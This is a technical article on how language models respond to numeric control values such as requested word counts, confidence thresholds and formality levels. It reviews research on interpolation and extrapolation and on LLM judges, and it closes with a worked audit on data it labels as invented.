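*Interpolation* means responding to values between those seen in training, and *extrapolation* means responding to values outside their range. Extrapolation is harder to predict because many functions fit the same examples. If a model is trained on requests for 100, 200 and 400 words, both "write the number of words requested" and "write the number of words requested, up to 400" fit its examples. The two rules also give the same result at 300 and differ only above 400, so a model that interpolates perfectly may still fail at 800.

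Averaging can also make separate responses look like a continuous function of the number requested. If a model answers requests for 300 words with 200 words half the time and 400 the other half, its average length is exactly 300, although every reply is off by 100 words.

### A blend of two embeddings

Researchers call it *conditioning* when they train a model with a control value in its input so that its output comes to depend on that value. They can build the input so that neighbouring values have to share what the model learns. Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, did this for word counts. Their prompts contain no digits for the length. The software instead adds one extra embedding to the input, which it mixes from two learned ones, $e_{\text{lower}}$ for the shortest length and $e_{\text{upper}}$ for the longest:

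$$e_c=\alpha\,e_{\text{lower}}+(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{upper}},\qquad\alpha=\frac{c_{\text{upper}}-c}{c_{\text{upper}}-c_{\text{lower}}}$$

With limits of 1 and 200 words, a request for 150 words has $\alpha=50/199$, or about 0.25, so the model receives a quarter of the lower embedding and three quarters of the upper one. A request for 151 words changes the mixture by only half a percentage point. Each training example adjusts both embeddings, so training on a 150-word answer also affects how the model responds to a request for 50 words.

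The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers of up to 200 words, with roughly equal numbers in each 25-word band. They then gave each model 1,000 instructions at ten target lengths from 20 to 200 words. Average lengths were almost exactly on target throughout, so they rose nearly in proportion to the number requested. For Llama-3-8B, 72% of replies were within 10% of the request, compared with 39% when the original model received the number in an ordinary sentence. Only 5% had exactly the right number of words.

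*Ruler* (2024) describes the opposite design, in which each length instruction has its own new token with its own embedding. Nothing in that design makes the embeddings for similar lengths alike. Samuel and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with both methods on different shares of the same data and measured how many replies were within 10 words of the target:

| Share of the training data | Separate tokens (Ruler) | Blended embedding (CIE) | Difference |
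|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 24.2% | 26.7% | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 3.5 points |
| 100% | 49.2% | 65.5% | 16.3 points |

The paper attributes the advantage to the blend, which gives similar lengths similar embeddings, so the model needs fewer examples of each. The blend did perform better every time. But if sharing between lengths were the main reason, the advantage should be largest when examples are scarce. Instead, it was smallest with a quarter of the data, and most of it appeared only between 75% and 100% of the data.

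With half the data, both methods also did worse than the original model did with an ordinary request, which scored 34.6%. This is probably because the new embeddings have no meaning at first, whereas the model has already learned something about "150 words" from text. The comparison lacks a model fine-tuned on the same answers with the length written in digits, which would benefit from both the training and the familiar number.

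The experiment doesn't test interpolation directly, because the training answers covered the whole range. A direct test would require removing all answers of, say, 90 to 110 words from the training data and then asking for 100. Extrapolation is impossible because the software replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. A request for 400 words would give the model the same input as a request for 200.

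Separate tokens are good enough when nobody needs the values in between. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) sorted chat replies into bands by score, gave each band a token, and trained a model on all of them, but always asked for the top band when using the model.

### Reasoning lengths from 100 to 4,000 tokens

The control value can also stay in the prompt as digits, with training spread over a very large number of values. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, ended each mathematics problem with an instruction such as "Think for 2,750 tokens", drawing the number evenly from 100 to 4,000. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. With $z=1$ for a right answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

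$$R=z-0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}}-n|$$

A right answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the target length gets 0. The right answer still scores higher until it misses by about 3,300 tokens. The penalty depends on the number of tokens, not the percentage, so a miss of 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03 whether the target is 200 or 3,600. The reward therefore does little to encourage percentage accuracy at short lengths.

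Training ran for 700 steps of 128 problems each, an average of about 23 problems for each of the 3,901 possible lengths. That seems too few for the model to learn a separate response to every length, so it probably learned something that applies across them. At that average, the four lengths tested (512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens) almost certainly all came up in training.

Aggarwal and Welleck report two measures of error. The mean error compares the average length with the target, so replies that are too long can offset ones that are too short, which can't happen with the root-mean-square error (RMSE). The last two columns are for a version trained for 500 more steps.

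| Kind of task | Mean error | RMSE | Mean error, longer training | RMSE, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 24% | 33% |

On mathematics, the average was nearly right, but individual replies varied widely. On general knowledge, the two measures were almost equal, which suggests that most replies missed in the same direction by a similar share. The largest errors came at the longest targets, on questions that need little reasoning, so the model presumably stopped early. More training on mathematics alone reduced the errors on the other tasks too, but slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics at long lengths.

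These tests used only familiar numbers, but on new tasks. A model can therefore learn a good response curve for mathematics and have a flatter one for trivia. The number affected how the model reasoned as well as how much it wrote. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token replies as in 512-token ones.

The tests don't measure extrapolation, since every target was inside the trained range. The software allowed up to 8,000 tokens during testing, so the tests could have included a target of 6,000. The LARFT tests described earlier don't measure extrapolation either.

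### Two thresholds, then four

Moon did leave some values out of training. The control value was a confidence threshold, and the prompts that included one used only 0.5 or 0.9. Moon first estimated the released OLMo 3 7B's chance of answering each of 2,276 quiz questions correctly, then fine-tuned it on those questions. The model learned to answer when that chance was above the threshold in the prompt, and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Moon also mixed in prompts with no threshold. For those, the model was trained to always answer.

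A second version used four thresholds. The table gives each version's coverage on 1,000 new questions. The second column shows the coverage that would have resulted from following the rule behind the training examples.

| Threshold | Rule | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 17% | 64% (trained) |
| 0.4 | 47% | not tested | 54% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 31% (trained) | 27% (trained) |
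| 0.6 | 27% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 18% | not tested | 7% (trained) |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 9% | not tested | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0% (trained) | 0% (trained) |

When the model was trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced coverage from 31% to 17%, when it should have raised it. Between the two trained values, coverage correctly fell as the threshold rose, but by the wrong amounts. At 0.6, coverage was 4%, while a straight line from 31% at 0.5 to 0% at 0.9 would give 23%.

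Both errors would make sense if the model had learned to answer some questions at 0.5 and to abstain at almost any other number. The training data made this rule easy to learn, because the examples at 0.5 mixed answers and abstentions, while only 3.3% of those at 0.9 were answers.

A smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B supports this explanation. Qwen was right more often than OLMo 3, so answering was the correct choice for 29% of its training questions at the 0.9 threshold. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, Qwen scored 0.09 on the scale where always abstaining scores 0, up from −0.05 before training. OLMo 3 scored about 0. But the Qwen result comes from one training run and 500 questions, and the two models differ in other ways.

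Training on four thresholds nearly restored the order. Coverage at every unseen threshold fell between the coverage at its two neighbours. At 0.4 it was 54%, not far from the halfway point of 46%. The model also became more consistent, with the share of questions it declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one falling from 14.6% to 0.1%.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from having more values. The second version also had 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, whereas the figures for the first version are averages of three runs. The second version's training also included 0.3, so nobody knows whether it would have responded correctly to a threshold below its trained range.

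The second version also failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at an unseen threshold such as 0.6 to match the rule for 0.6 better than the rules for 0.5 and 0.7. It failed at all four unseen thresholds. One reason may be that the model answered too few questions at thresholds of 0.5 and above, which makes its decisions resemble those for a stricter threshold. But a model that treated 0.6 as 0.5 for some questions and as 0.7 for others would also fail the test, and its coverage would still fall between its coverage at 0.5 and at 0.7. The results therefore show that the model's response was well ordered, but not that it applied 0.6 as a quantity.

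Whatever the model learned also depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to over 90% in the first version, and from about 5% to 93% in the second. When the prompt gave penalties for errors instead of a threshold, the first version answered 32% to 42% of questions, and it didn't answer fewer when the penalty was higher.

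Training one model for all values may also have a drawback. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi, Wang and Li in which a single model responded only weakly to the penalty in its prompt. When the penalty was high, models they trained for just one penalty did better than an external threshold. Separate responses to each value can be very accurate if users ask only for the trained values.

### Choosing which weights to train on

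A developer who can't train on every value has to decide which ones to include. For preference weights, Lee and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the aims. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which for two aims with weights $w$ and $1-w$ has a density proportional to

$$w^{a_1-1}(1-w)^{a_2-1}$$

When $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal, one number sets where the training weights fall:

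| $a_1=a_2$ | Where most weights fall | Weights below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Near the two ends | 41% |
| 1 | Evenly across the range | 20% |
| 5 | Near 50/50 | 0.2% |

With a value of 5, training almost never includes a request such as "95% harmless, 5% helpful". Yet this was the best of the three settings for harmlessness against helpfulness, and the model still covered a wide range of trade-offs. For humour against helpfulness, it was the worst setting, and the model's replies covered much less of the range. How well the model follows a requested value therefore can't depend only on how far that value is from the trained ones. Perhaps the model could produce extremely harmless replies without training on such requests because it could already refuse, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

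Sampling more widely doesn't guarantee good results at every weight, because ordinary training improves the average result across them. Suppose 10% of the training weights are hard for the model. A change that improves scores by one point on the other 90% and lowers them by one point on the hard ones raises the average by 0.8 points, so training will favour it.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. The software samples some weights, scores the model's replies, and updates each parameter by

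$$a_i\leftarrow a_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}$$

Here $g_i$ estimates how much the average score would rise if $a_i$ were larger, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If raising $a_i$ would raise the score, the software lowers $a_i$, so training moves towards the weights with the lowest scores. For humour against helpfulness, this method gave better results than any of the three fixed distributions. For harmlessness against helpfulness, it covered about the same range as the setting of 5, with better trade-offs within that range.

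With harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's weighted score at its worst weight was also higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.41 for the next best method. That comparison is between completely different training methods, though, so the tests against fixed distributions are better evidence about the choice of weights. On summaries, where the two aims barely conflicted, MAESTRO's lowest score was −0.28, below the best method's −0.18.

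A low score is not always a sign of too little training. If the attainable scores lie on a quarter circle, as in the earlier example of weighted sums, the best possible total is

$$\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}$$

The best possible score is 1 at 100/0, 0.82 at 80/20 and 0.71 at 50/50. Even a perfect model would score lowest at 50/50, so the software would keep adding training there even though the score could not improve. Looking for the largest gap between the model's score and the best possible one would work better, but finding the best possible score could mean training a separate model for each weight.

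### Asking for more than the data contains

Researchers have studied extrapolation more directly in games and simulated robots. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced a network that learns from recorded runs. Each step is labeled with its *return*, the total reward from that point to the end of the run. A user requests a return, and the network chooses actions that fit it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the software subtracts each reward received from the requested return. If the user requests 100 and the network receives a reward of 30, the next request is for 70.

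In the original experiments, the returns achieved were highly correlated with the returns requested on every task. The two matched almost perfectly on the game Pong and two simulated walking robots. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, the researchers could also request a higher return than any in the data, and they concluded that the network can sometimes extrapolate.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) concludes, less favourably, that the original network can't align the actual return with the requested one. The two findings are compatible, because the correlation can be high whenever the actual return rises steadily with the requested one, even if the amounts differ. The later paper measures the average absolute gap between the two returns, which includes those differences.

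*Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a small example of how extrapolation can fail. A game has two steps, and choosing the second action both times earns the maximum return of 2. The recorded runs from the starting position earned only 1, and they began with either action equally often. The network was therefore never trained on a request for 2 at the start. If it treats 2 like 1, the nearest request in its training data, it begins with the wrong action half the time.

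This corresponds to the "separate responses" column of the first table, but in another setting. The proof assumes, rather than shows, that a network handles an unseen request as a mixture of familiar ones, and the Seaquest results suggest that some networks don't.

A gap in the middle of the training data can also cause problems. In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025), researchers removed all examples with an action between −0.5 and 0.5, including the best ones. Decision Transformer struggled to find the missing actions, while methods that also used an estimate of each action's value could choose them. This is only indirect evidence about unseen control values, because the gap was in the actions and not in the requested returns.

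*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training objective doesn't constrain what the network does when asked for returns far above those in the data. It also describes a problem that can arise within the trained range. Suppose a safe action always earns 60, and a gamble earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every recorded run with a return of 100 used the gamble, so a network asked for 100 will gamble and earn 10 on average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists this reliance on luck among the known limits of the approach, along with the strong assumptions the approach needs to find the best policy.

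Labels for text can have the same weakness. If a judge's scores for humour are partly random, a model trained to write replies that scored 9 may learn a style that gets a 9 only occasionally. Word counts don't have this problem because they can be measured exactly.

Extrapolation may also explain some of the flat curves in LIFEBench, where GPT-4o mini never averaged much more than 1,500 words, no matter how many the prompt specified. A model trained mostly on shorter replies could behave like the function that follows the request up to a limit. But the lengths in GPT-4o mini's training data aren't public, so LIFEBench can't show whether this is the cause or something else is, such as a learned preference for short answers.

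### Round numbers

Ordinary text also trains models on control values, but it probably covers them very unevenly. People presumably ask for 500 words far more often than for 470, and write "75%" more often than "73%". A model that learned a separate response to each number from such text would follow common numbers best and might treat 470 as 500.

There is better evidence about the numbers models write than about the numbers they read. When Moon asked SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, how likely its answers were to be right, it wrote exactly 75% for between 32% and 75% of them, depending on which of three training stages was tested. This fits Dai and Wang's finding that larger models tend to write multiples of five.

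Such a habit can make a gradual setting take effect in jumps. Suppose software shows an answer only if SmolLM3's stated confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 74% to 76% hides every answer marked 75%, which cuts the share of answers shown by between 32 and 75 percentage points. Raising it from 76% to 79% may change almost nothing.

Further training doesn't necessarily remove the habit. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state a confidence close to its estimated chance of being right, which varied from question to question. In two of three runs, the trained model gave 29% as its confidence for about 99% of its answers. This single, non-round figure replaced the high ones it usually gave. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the same training and used 14 different figures.

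Existing tests provide very little evidence about how the values seen in training affect the way models handle other numbers in instructions. Samuel and colleagues used multiples of 20 words, Lee and colleagues used multiples of 10%, and three of the four lengths in the L1 tests are powers of two, which are common in writing about computers. The failures that Dong and colleagues found when a limit changed from 600 words to 610 may be unrelated to roundness. None of these studies measured how often each number appears in instructions in the training text. Without that count, even a clear advantage for 500 words over 470 could have a cause other than frequency, such as how the tokenizer splits the two numbers.

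## How to check that a model follows a number by degrees

Suppose a developer tests a seven-level formality setting by checking whether a judge rates each letter within one point of the level requested. A model that writes every letter at 4 passes at levels 3, 4 and 5, or 43% of the time. A model whose letters rise in equal steps from 3 to 5 also scores 43%, even though its letters become more formal at every level. A model with only three styles, rated 2, 4 and 6, can pass at every level. The pass rate can therefore be highest for the model with the coarsest control, and it doesn't distinguish a model that follows the number over a narrow range from one that ignores it. A better test records the direction and size of every miss and compares each prompt's outputs across levels.

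### Designing the test

The tester first has to decide which claim to test. Testing whether higher numbers produce more formal letters requires only a rater that can tell which of two letters is more formal. Testing whether the steps are even also requires a scale on which equal gaps represent equal differences in formality. Tests of proportion and exactness suit word counts but not formality.

It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect must be to count as evidence. Moon fixed the hypotheses and cut-offs for the threshold tests before grading the replies. The small models scored 0.037 out of 1 for applying a threshold to a supplied probability. That score was statistically distinguishable from zero, but far below 0.10, the limit Moon had set for a clear "no". Without that limit, someone could have reported the result as evidence that the models follow the threshold.

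The values should cover the whole range that users can request, and some should be irregular, such as 317 words or formality 37 out of 100. Each request needs a new conversation, because a model that can read its previous letter could just make the next one more formal. The same values should also appear in several wordings, since the WISE tests found large differences between wordings of the same word-count request.

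Every value needs many replies, but extra prompts usually help more than extra replies to the same prompt. Suppose a tester uses $P$ prompts and collects $m$ replies to each at every level. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation among replies to one prompt at one level, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true step from one prompt to another. The standard error of the average step between two levels is then

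$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+2\sigma^2/m}{P}}$$

With $\tau=1$, $\sigma=0.5$, 20 prompts and 5 replies per prompt, the standard error is 0.23. Increasing the replies to 100 per prompt lowers it only to 0.22, while doubling the number of prompts lowers it to 0.17. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) collected 185,271 usable ratings of just 20 texts, and based its margins of error on the 20 texts because extra ratings of the same texts add little precision.

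### Telling a quantity from a label

A developer can leave some values out of training and then test the model on them. Outsiders don't know which values were in a model's training data, so they must use values that are probably rare. If the model treats 317 words as 300, requests for 300 and 317 words will produce the same average length. When replies to the same request vary by about 30 words, roughly 50 replies to each request are usually enough to detect the 17-word difference. The tester should also plot the individual lengths, because a mixture of 300-word and 350-word replies could average 317.

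Changing the scale tests whether the model uses a number's position in its range. On scales that start at 0, 7 out of 10 should have the same effect as 70 out of 100. On a scale from 1 to 10, a 7 is only two thirds of the way up. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this check on LLM judges, which write the number instead of reading it. They had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, then converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judge's most common score was 5, which converts to 100. In a further test on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80. It gave that score to 58% of answers, apparently because 7.0 is a familiar round number and the top of the scale is not.

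Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer made its scores more consistent across scales. The share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 65% to 3% on a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% on open-ended questions. A scale-change test of a formality setting should therefore describe both ends of each scale, so that a failure can't be due simply to leaving 100 undefined.

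Changing the unit is a more demanding test. For example, a model that follows a 75% threshold should make the same decisions when the prompt instead states the equivalent penalty for errors. But failure is harder to interpret, because the model might handle each quantity correctly and still convert badly between them.

A *placebo number* is one that should have no effect on the property being tested, such as "this is letter 6 of 7" in a prompt that doesn't mention formality. If letter 6 comes out more formal than letter 2, the digit itself is affecting the style. The tester also needs a version of the prompt with no number, because adding a number may change the output regardless of its value. Kapetanovic and colleagues found signs of this when they added an irrelevant earlier score to a judge's prompt. When they looked more closely at the token probabilities, mostly GPT-4.1's, they found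 that adding the score and its accompanying text shifted the ratings markedly, but changing the score made little further difference.

The words around a number need the same check. Moon's "I abstain" line raised average abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. A tester who compared a prompt that had both the line and a threshold with one that had neither would wrongly attribute that increase to the threshold.

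Finally, the tester should count reversals, cases where a higher value gives less of what was requested for the same prompt. The count depends on how the tester classifies the replies. When Moon counted a reply as an abstention only if it declared the abstention in its first sentence, the three OLMo 3 checkpoints had reversals on 32% to 54% of questions, and the other nine had them on at most 2.3%.

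When outputs vary from run to run, even a perfect model will show some reversals. If the true step between two levels is $\delta$ and the tester averages $m$ replies at each, the chance that the averages come out in the wrong order is approximately

$$P(\text{reversal})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% if the step is zero and falls towards 0% as the step grows. The tester should compare the observed number of reversals with the number this formula predicts for a model that follows the claim.

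### The judge as a measuring instrument

Uneven ratings can come from the judge as well as from the model. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treat a judge like an exam whose questions have different difficulties. If $\theta$ is the underlying amount of the property in a text, the chance that the judge gives a score of at least $k$ is

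$$P(\text{score}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta_k)}}$$

$\alpha$ sets how sharply the judge separates texts, and $\beta_k$ is the amount at which a score of $k$ or more becomes more likely than not. The $\beta_k$ need not be evenly spaced. If a judge's cut-offs for 5, 6 and 7 are at 1.0, 1.2 and 2.5, and the letters become steadily more formal, the scores will pass quickly from 4 to 6 and then stay at 6 until the formality reaches 2.5, so the model will appear to stall. Choi and colleagues check a judge's stability by making small changes to its prompt, such as typing errors and synonyms, before comparing it with people.

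Recent language models used as judges can rate simple properties well on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and 500 for toxicity. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Across all prompts and scales, the models' average ratings differed from people's by 0.11 points. The typical error on individual sentences was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and usually over 0.5 for toxicity. Changing only the rating scale could shift a model's average by up to 0.93 points.

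A constant error has little effect on a test of a control value, because it cancels out when the tester subtracts one level's average from another's. An error that grows towards one end of the scale remains in that difference, and an overall average can hide it.

The studies differ on which scale is best. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got slightly smaller errors with scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 than with seven-point scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the closest agreement with people on a scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. A tester should therefore try the judge on texts that people have already rated for the same property. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly checked it against people.

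A summary statistic can't replace that check. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculated a standard reliability coefficient for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on a set of responses and got 0.52. Verdicts with no errors also gave 0.52, so the coefficient mostly reflected the responses rather than the judge.

The judge should not see the level requested. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, the irrelevant earlier scores were all below 4 on a scale of 0 to 5, and adding them lowered the ratings of seven of the eight judges. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. In the one case where they tried it, telling the judge to disregard the information did not reduce the drop. They didn't show judges a requested level, but a similar pull would make a model look more obedient than it is. If a model's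 true slope is 0.3 and the judge's rating is 80% the letter and 20% the request, the measured slope is

$$0.8\times0.3+0.2\times1=0.44$$

Single ratings are also noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, and even the most stable judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Averaging several ratings reduces this noise but leaves any bias the ratings share.

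Blind pairwise comparison avoids the uneven scale and is good for testing whether the letters rank in the expected order. With enough comparisons, an Elo-type scale can also give the distances between them. But the verdict can depend on which letter the judge sees first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, a fairly strong judge, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the two answers. Asking the same judge repeatedly barely helped, because judges tended to repeat their errors. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% with five votes instead of one. Each pair should therefore go to the judge in both orders, with a changed verdict counted as a tie.

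Neighbouring levels are the hardest pairs to compare, since one model wrote both letters and they may differ only slightly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on answers that all came from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these cases. People were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in the more complex tasks, and took over ten minutes per comparison, so a few human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In Zhang and colleagues' study of style settings, the human ratings came from three of the authors and covered 126 texts.

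These methods work best together. An LLM judge can rate every output to estimate how much changes at each step, and pairwise comparisons can check whether neighbouring levels are in the right order. Several people can then compare a smaller blind sample, taken mainly from the steps where the judge found little or no change.

### When the scorer is part of the system

The measure should also be one the developer hasn't used to train or steer the model. *ScoreDial* (Tang, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a system for generating images. A user requests a value between 0 and 1 for a visual property, such as how slip-resistant a tyre tread looks or how translucent a bar of soap is. The researchers fitted a scoring model to between 100 and 479 images that people had rated. While ScoreDial generates an image, it repeatedly compares the image's score with the requested value and adjusts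 the image to reduce the difference.

ScoreDial's average error by that scoring model was at most 0.013 for each of the four properties tested, over requests from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers then fitted a second scoring model to the same human ratings, using an image-recognition network that had played no part in generating the images. When the request rose by 0.8, the second model's score rose by only 0.19 to 0.45.

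That gap exaggerates the problem somewhat. A scoring model fitted to limited data tends to give predictions that vary less than the true ratings, so its score might rise by less than 0.8 even for perfect images. Tang and colleagues don't treat 0.8 as the target for the independent score, because ScoreDial corrects its images using only the first scorer. They use the independent score to compare methods instead. The results for tyres show the danger more clearly:

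| Method (tyre images) | Average error, own scorer | Rise in the independent score |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreDial | 0.013 | 0.285 |
| ScoreDial without training on requested values | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| MPGD-flow, an earlier kind of guidance | 0.003 | −0.021 |
| Number in the text prompt | 0.267 | −0.014 |

MPGD-flow matched its own scorer best, but the independent score didn't rise at all. The method probably made small changes to the image that affect its scorer without changing how slip-resistant the tyre looks. People agreed with the independent scorer. When shown a row of images from each method, they chose ScoreDial's over MPGD-flow's as the clearer progression in 95% of judgments for tyres and 97% for soap. When 15 people rated ScoreDial's images without knowing the requests, a straight-line fit to the requested value explained 67% of the variation in average ratings for tyres and 79% for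 soap.

The same thing could happen with text. If a developer rewards a model for letters that one judge rates 6, the model may learn phrases that the judge overrates. A second judge is a better check, but it may share the first one's biases, especially if it comes from the same developer. Human comparisons are therefore most useful for systems that developers have tuned with a judge.

### A worked audit with invented data

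Suppose a company sells a writing assistant with a formality dial from 1 to 7. The company claims that each level is more formal than the last, that the levels are evenly spaced, and that the dial runs from very casual to very formal. All the data in this example are invented.

An auditor writes ten letter-writing tasks and puts each into two wordings, "formality: 4/7" and "write this at level 4 of 7 for formality", which makes 20 prompts. With 7 levels and 5 samples of each, the assistant writes

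$$7\times20\times5=700\text{ letters}$$

A judge that the company has not used reads the letters in random order, without seeing the level, and rates each one from 1 to 7. Ratings of letters written for the same prompt and level have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Level | Mean rating | Rise from level below | 95% interval for the rise | Prompts whose rating fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | | | |
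| 2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 5 of 20 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 6 of 20 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 4 of 20 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 3 of 20 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 7 of 20 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 8 of 20 |

The usual summaries look good. The means are in perfect order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. The slope is

$$\frac{-3(2.6)-2(2.8)-3.0+5.2+2(5.3)+3(5.4)}{28}=\frac{15.6}{28}=0.56$$

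which is well above the 0.32 that Zhang and colleagues measured for numeric prompts. The rise from level 3 to level 5 even looks gradual.

The apparent slope comes from averaging two groups of prompts. Each prompt jumps by about two points, either between levels 3 and 4 or between levels 4 and 5. At level 4, ten prompts average 5.1 and the other ten average 3.1, with none near the overall average of 4.1. Nine of the ten prompts that jump early use the wording "formality: 4/7", so the position of the jump depends mostly on the wording. The split between early and late jumps also explains the wide intervals for those two steps.

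In 33 of the 120 pairs of neighbouring levels, the letters at the higher level are less formal on average. If the total rise of 2.8 points were spread evenly, each step would be 0.47. The standard error of the difference between two five-letter averages is $0.5\sqrt{2/5}=0.32$, so the chance of a reversal would be $\Phi(-0.47/0.32)$, or about 7%, which would give about 8 reversals in 120 pairs. If the level had no effect, there would be about 60. Only one of the observed drops exceeds two standard errors, so the assistant probably isn't making letters less formal at higher levels. Its response is nearly flat over most of the scale, so random variation can easily put two levels in the wrong order.

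The judge might be unable to tell very formal letters from fairly formal ones, so the auditor shows people 100 pairs of letters, one from level 6 and one from level 7, and asks which letter is more formal without revealing the levels. They choose the level-7 letter 53 times, which is consistent with guessing. In 100 pairs from levels 3 and 5, they choose the level-5 letter 96 times.

To check the range, the auditor has the judge rate reference letters that people wrote to be as casual or as formal as possible. The casual letters average 1.8 and the formal ones 6.0, a range of 4.2 points. The dial's 2.8 points cover 67% of that range.

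Another 500 letters cover a change of scale and a placebo. Levels 2, 4 and 6 out of 7 become 17, 50 and 83 on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings on the new scale are 2.7, 5.1 and 5.3, compared with 2.8, 4.1 and 5.3 on the original. All 20 prompts produce the formal style at 50 out of 100, but only half do at 4 out of 7. The placebo phrases "this is letter 2 of 7" and "this is letter 6 of 7" give ratings of 3.9 and 4.0.

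| Claim or check | Limit set before the test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every level is more formal than the last | All 6 intervals above zero | 4 of 6 | Fail |
| The steps are even | No two neighbouring steps supply over half the rise | Levels 3 to 5 supply 2.2 of 2.8 points, or 79% | Fail |
| The dial covers the full range | At least 80% of the reference range | 67% | Fail |
| A change of scale has no effect | Differences of at most 0.3 | 1.0 at the midpoint | Fail |
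| A placebo number has no effect | A difference of at most 0.3 | 0.1 | Pass |

The dial works like a switch between a fairly casual style and a fairly formal one, with slight gradation at the casual end. Users who move it from 5 to 7 will get essentially the same letter. The placebo result shows that the assistant responds to the formality instruction, not just to the presence of a digit in the prompt.

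### What a developer could promise

The company could honestly sell this as a two-position setting. To keep seven levels, it could look for better instructions to use at each level, as Zhou and colleagues did with phrases, and then repeat the audit on new prompts.

To be testable, a promise about a numeric setting must include the model version, the kinds of text, the range of values, the measuring method and the size of the effect. For example, a seller might write, "For English business letters, raising the formality setting by two levels makes the text more formal in at least 90% of prompts, according to blind human comparison." This is narrower than "precise control of tone", but testing could show it to be false, and a buyer knows what to expect.

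An outsider with access to the assistant and some money for raters could check this promise. The prompts should be new, since a developer can tune a model to a published test set. If the letter becomes more formal in all of 29 randomly chosen prompts, the outsider can be 95% confident that the true share is above 90%, because a share of 90% would produce 29 successes out of 29 less than 5% of the time ($0.9^{29}\approx0.047$). With one failure, the outsider would need 46 prompts in total for the same confidence.

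The outsider should also publish the letters, the raw verdicts and the rules for handling unclear ones, because a lot can depend on these details. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and they hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

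The test needs fixed versions of both the model and the judge. If an updated judge rates the same letters differently, the dial hasn't changed. If the company updates the assistant, even a careful audit no longer describes the current product, so the promise should either name the version it covers or commit the company to repeating the test.
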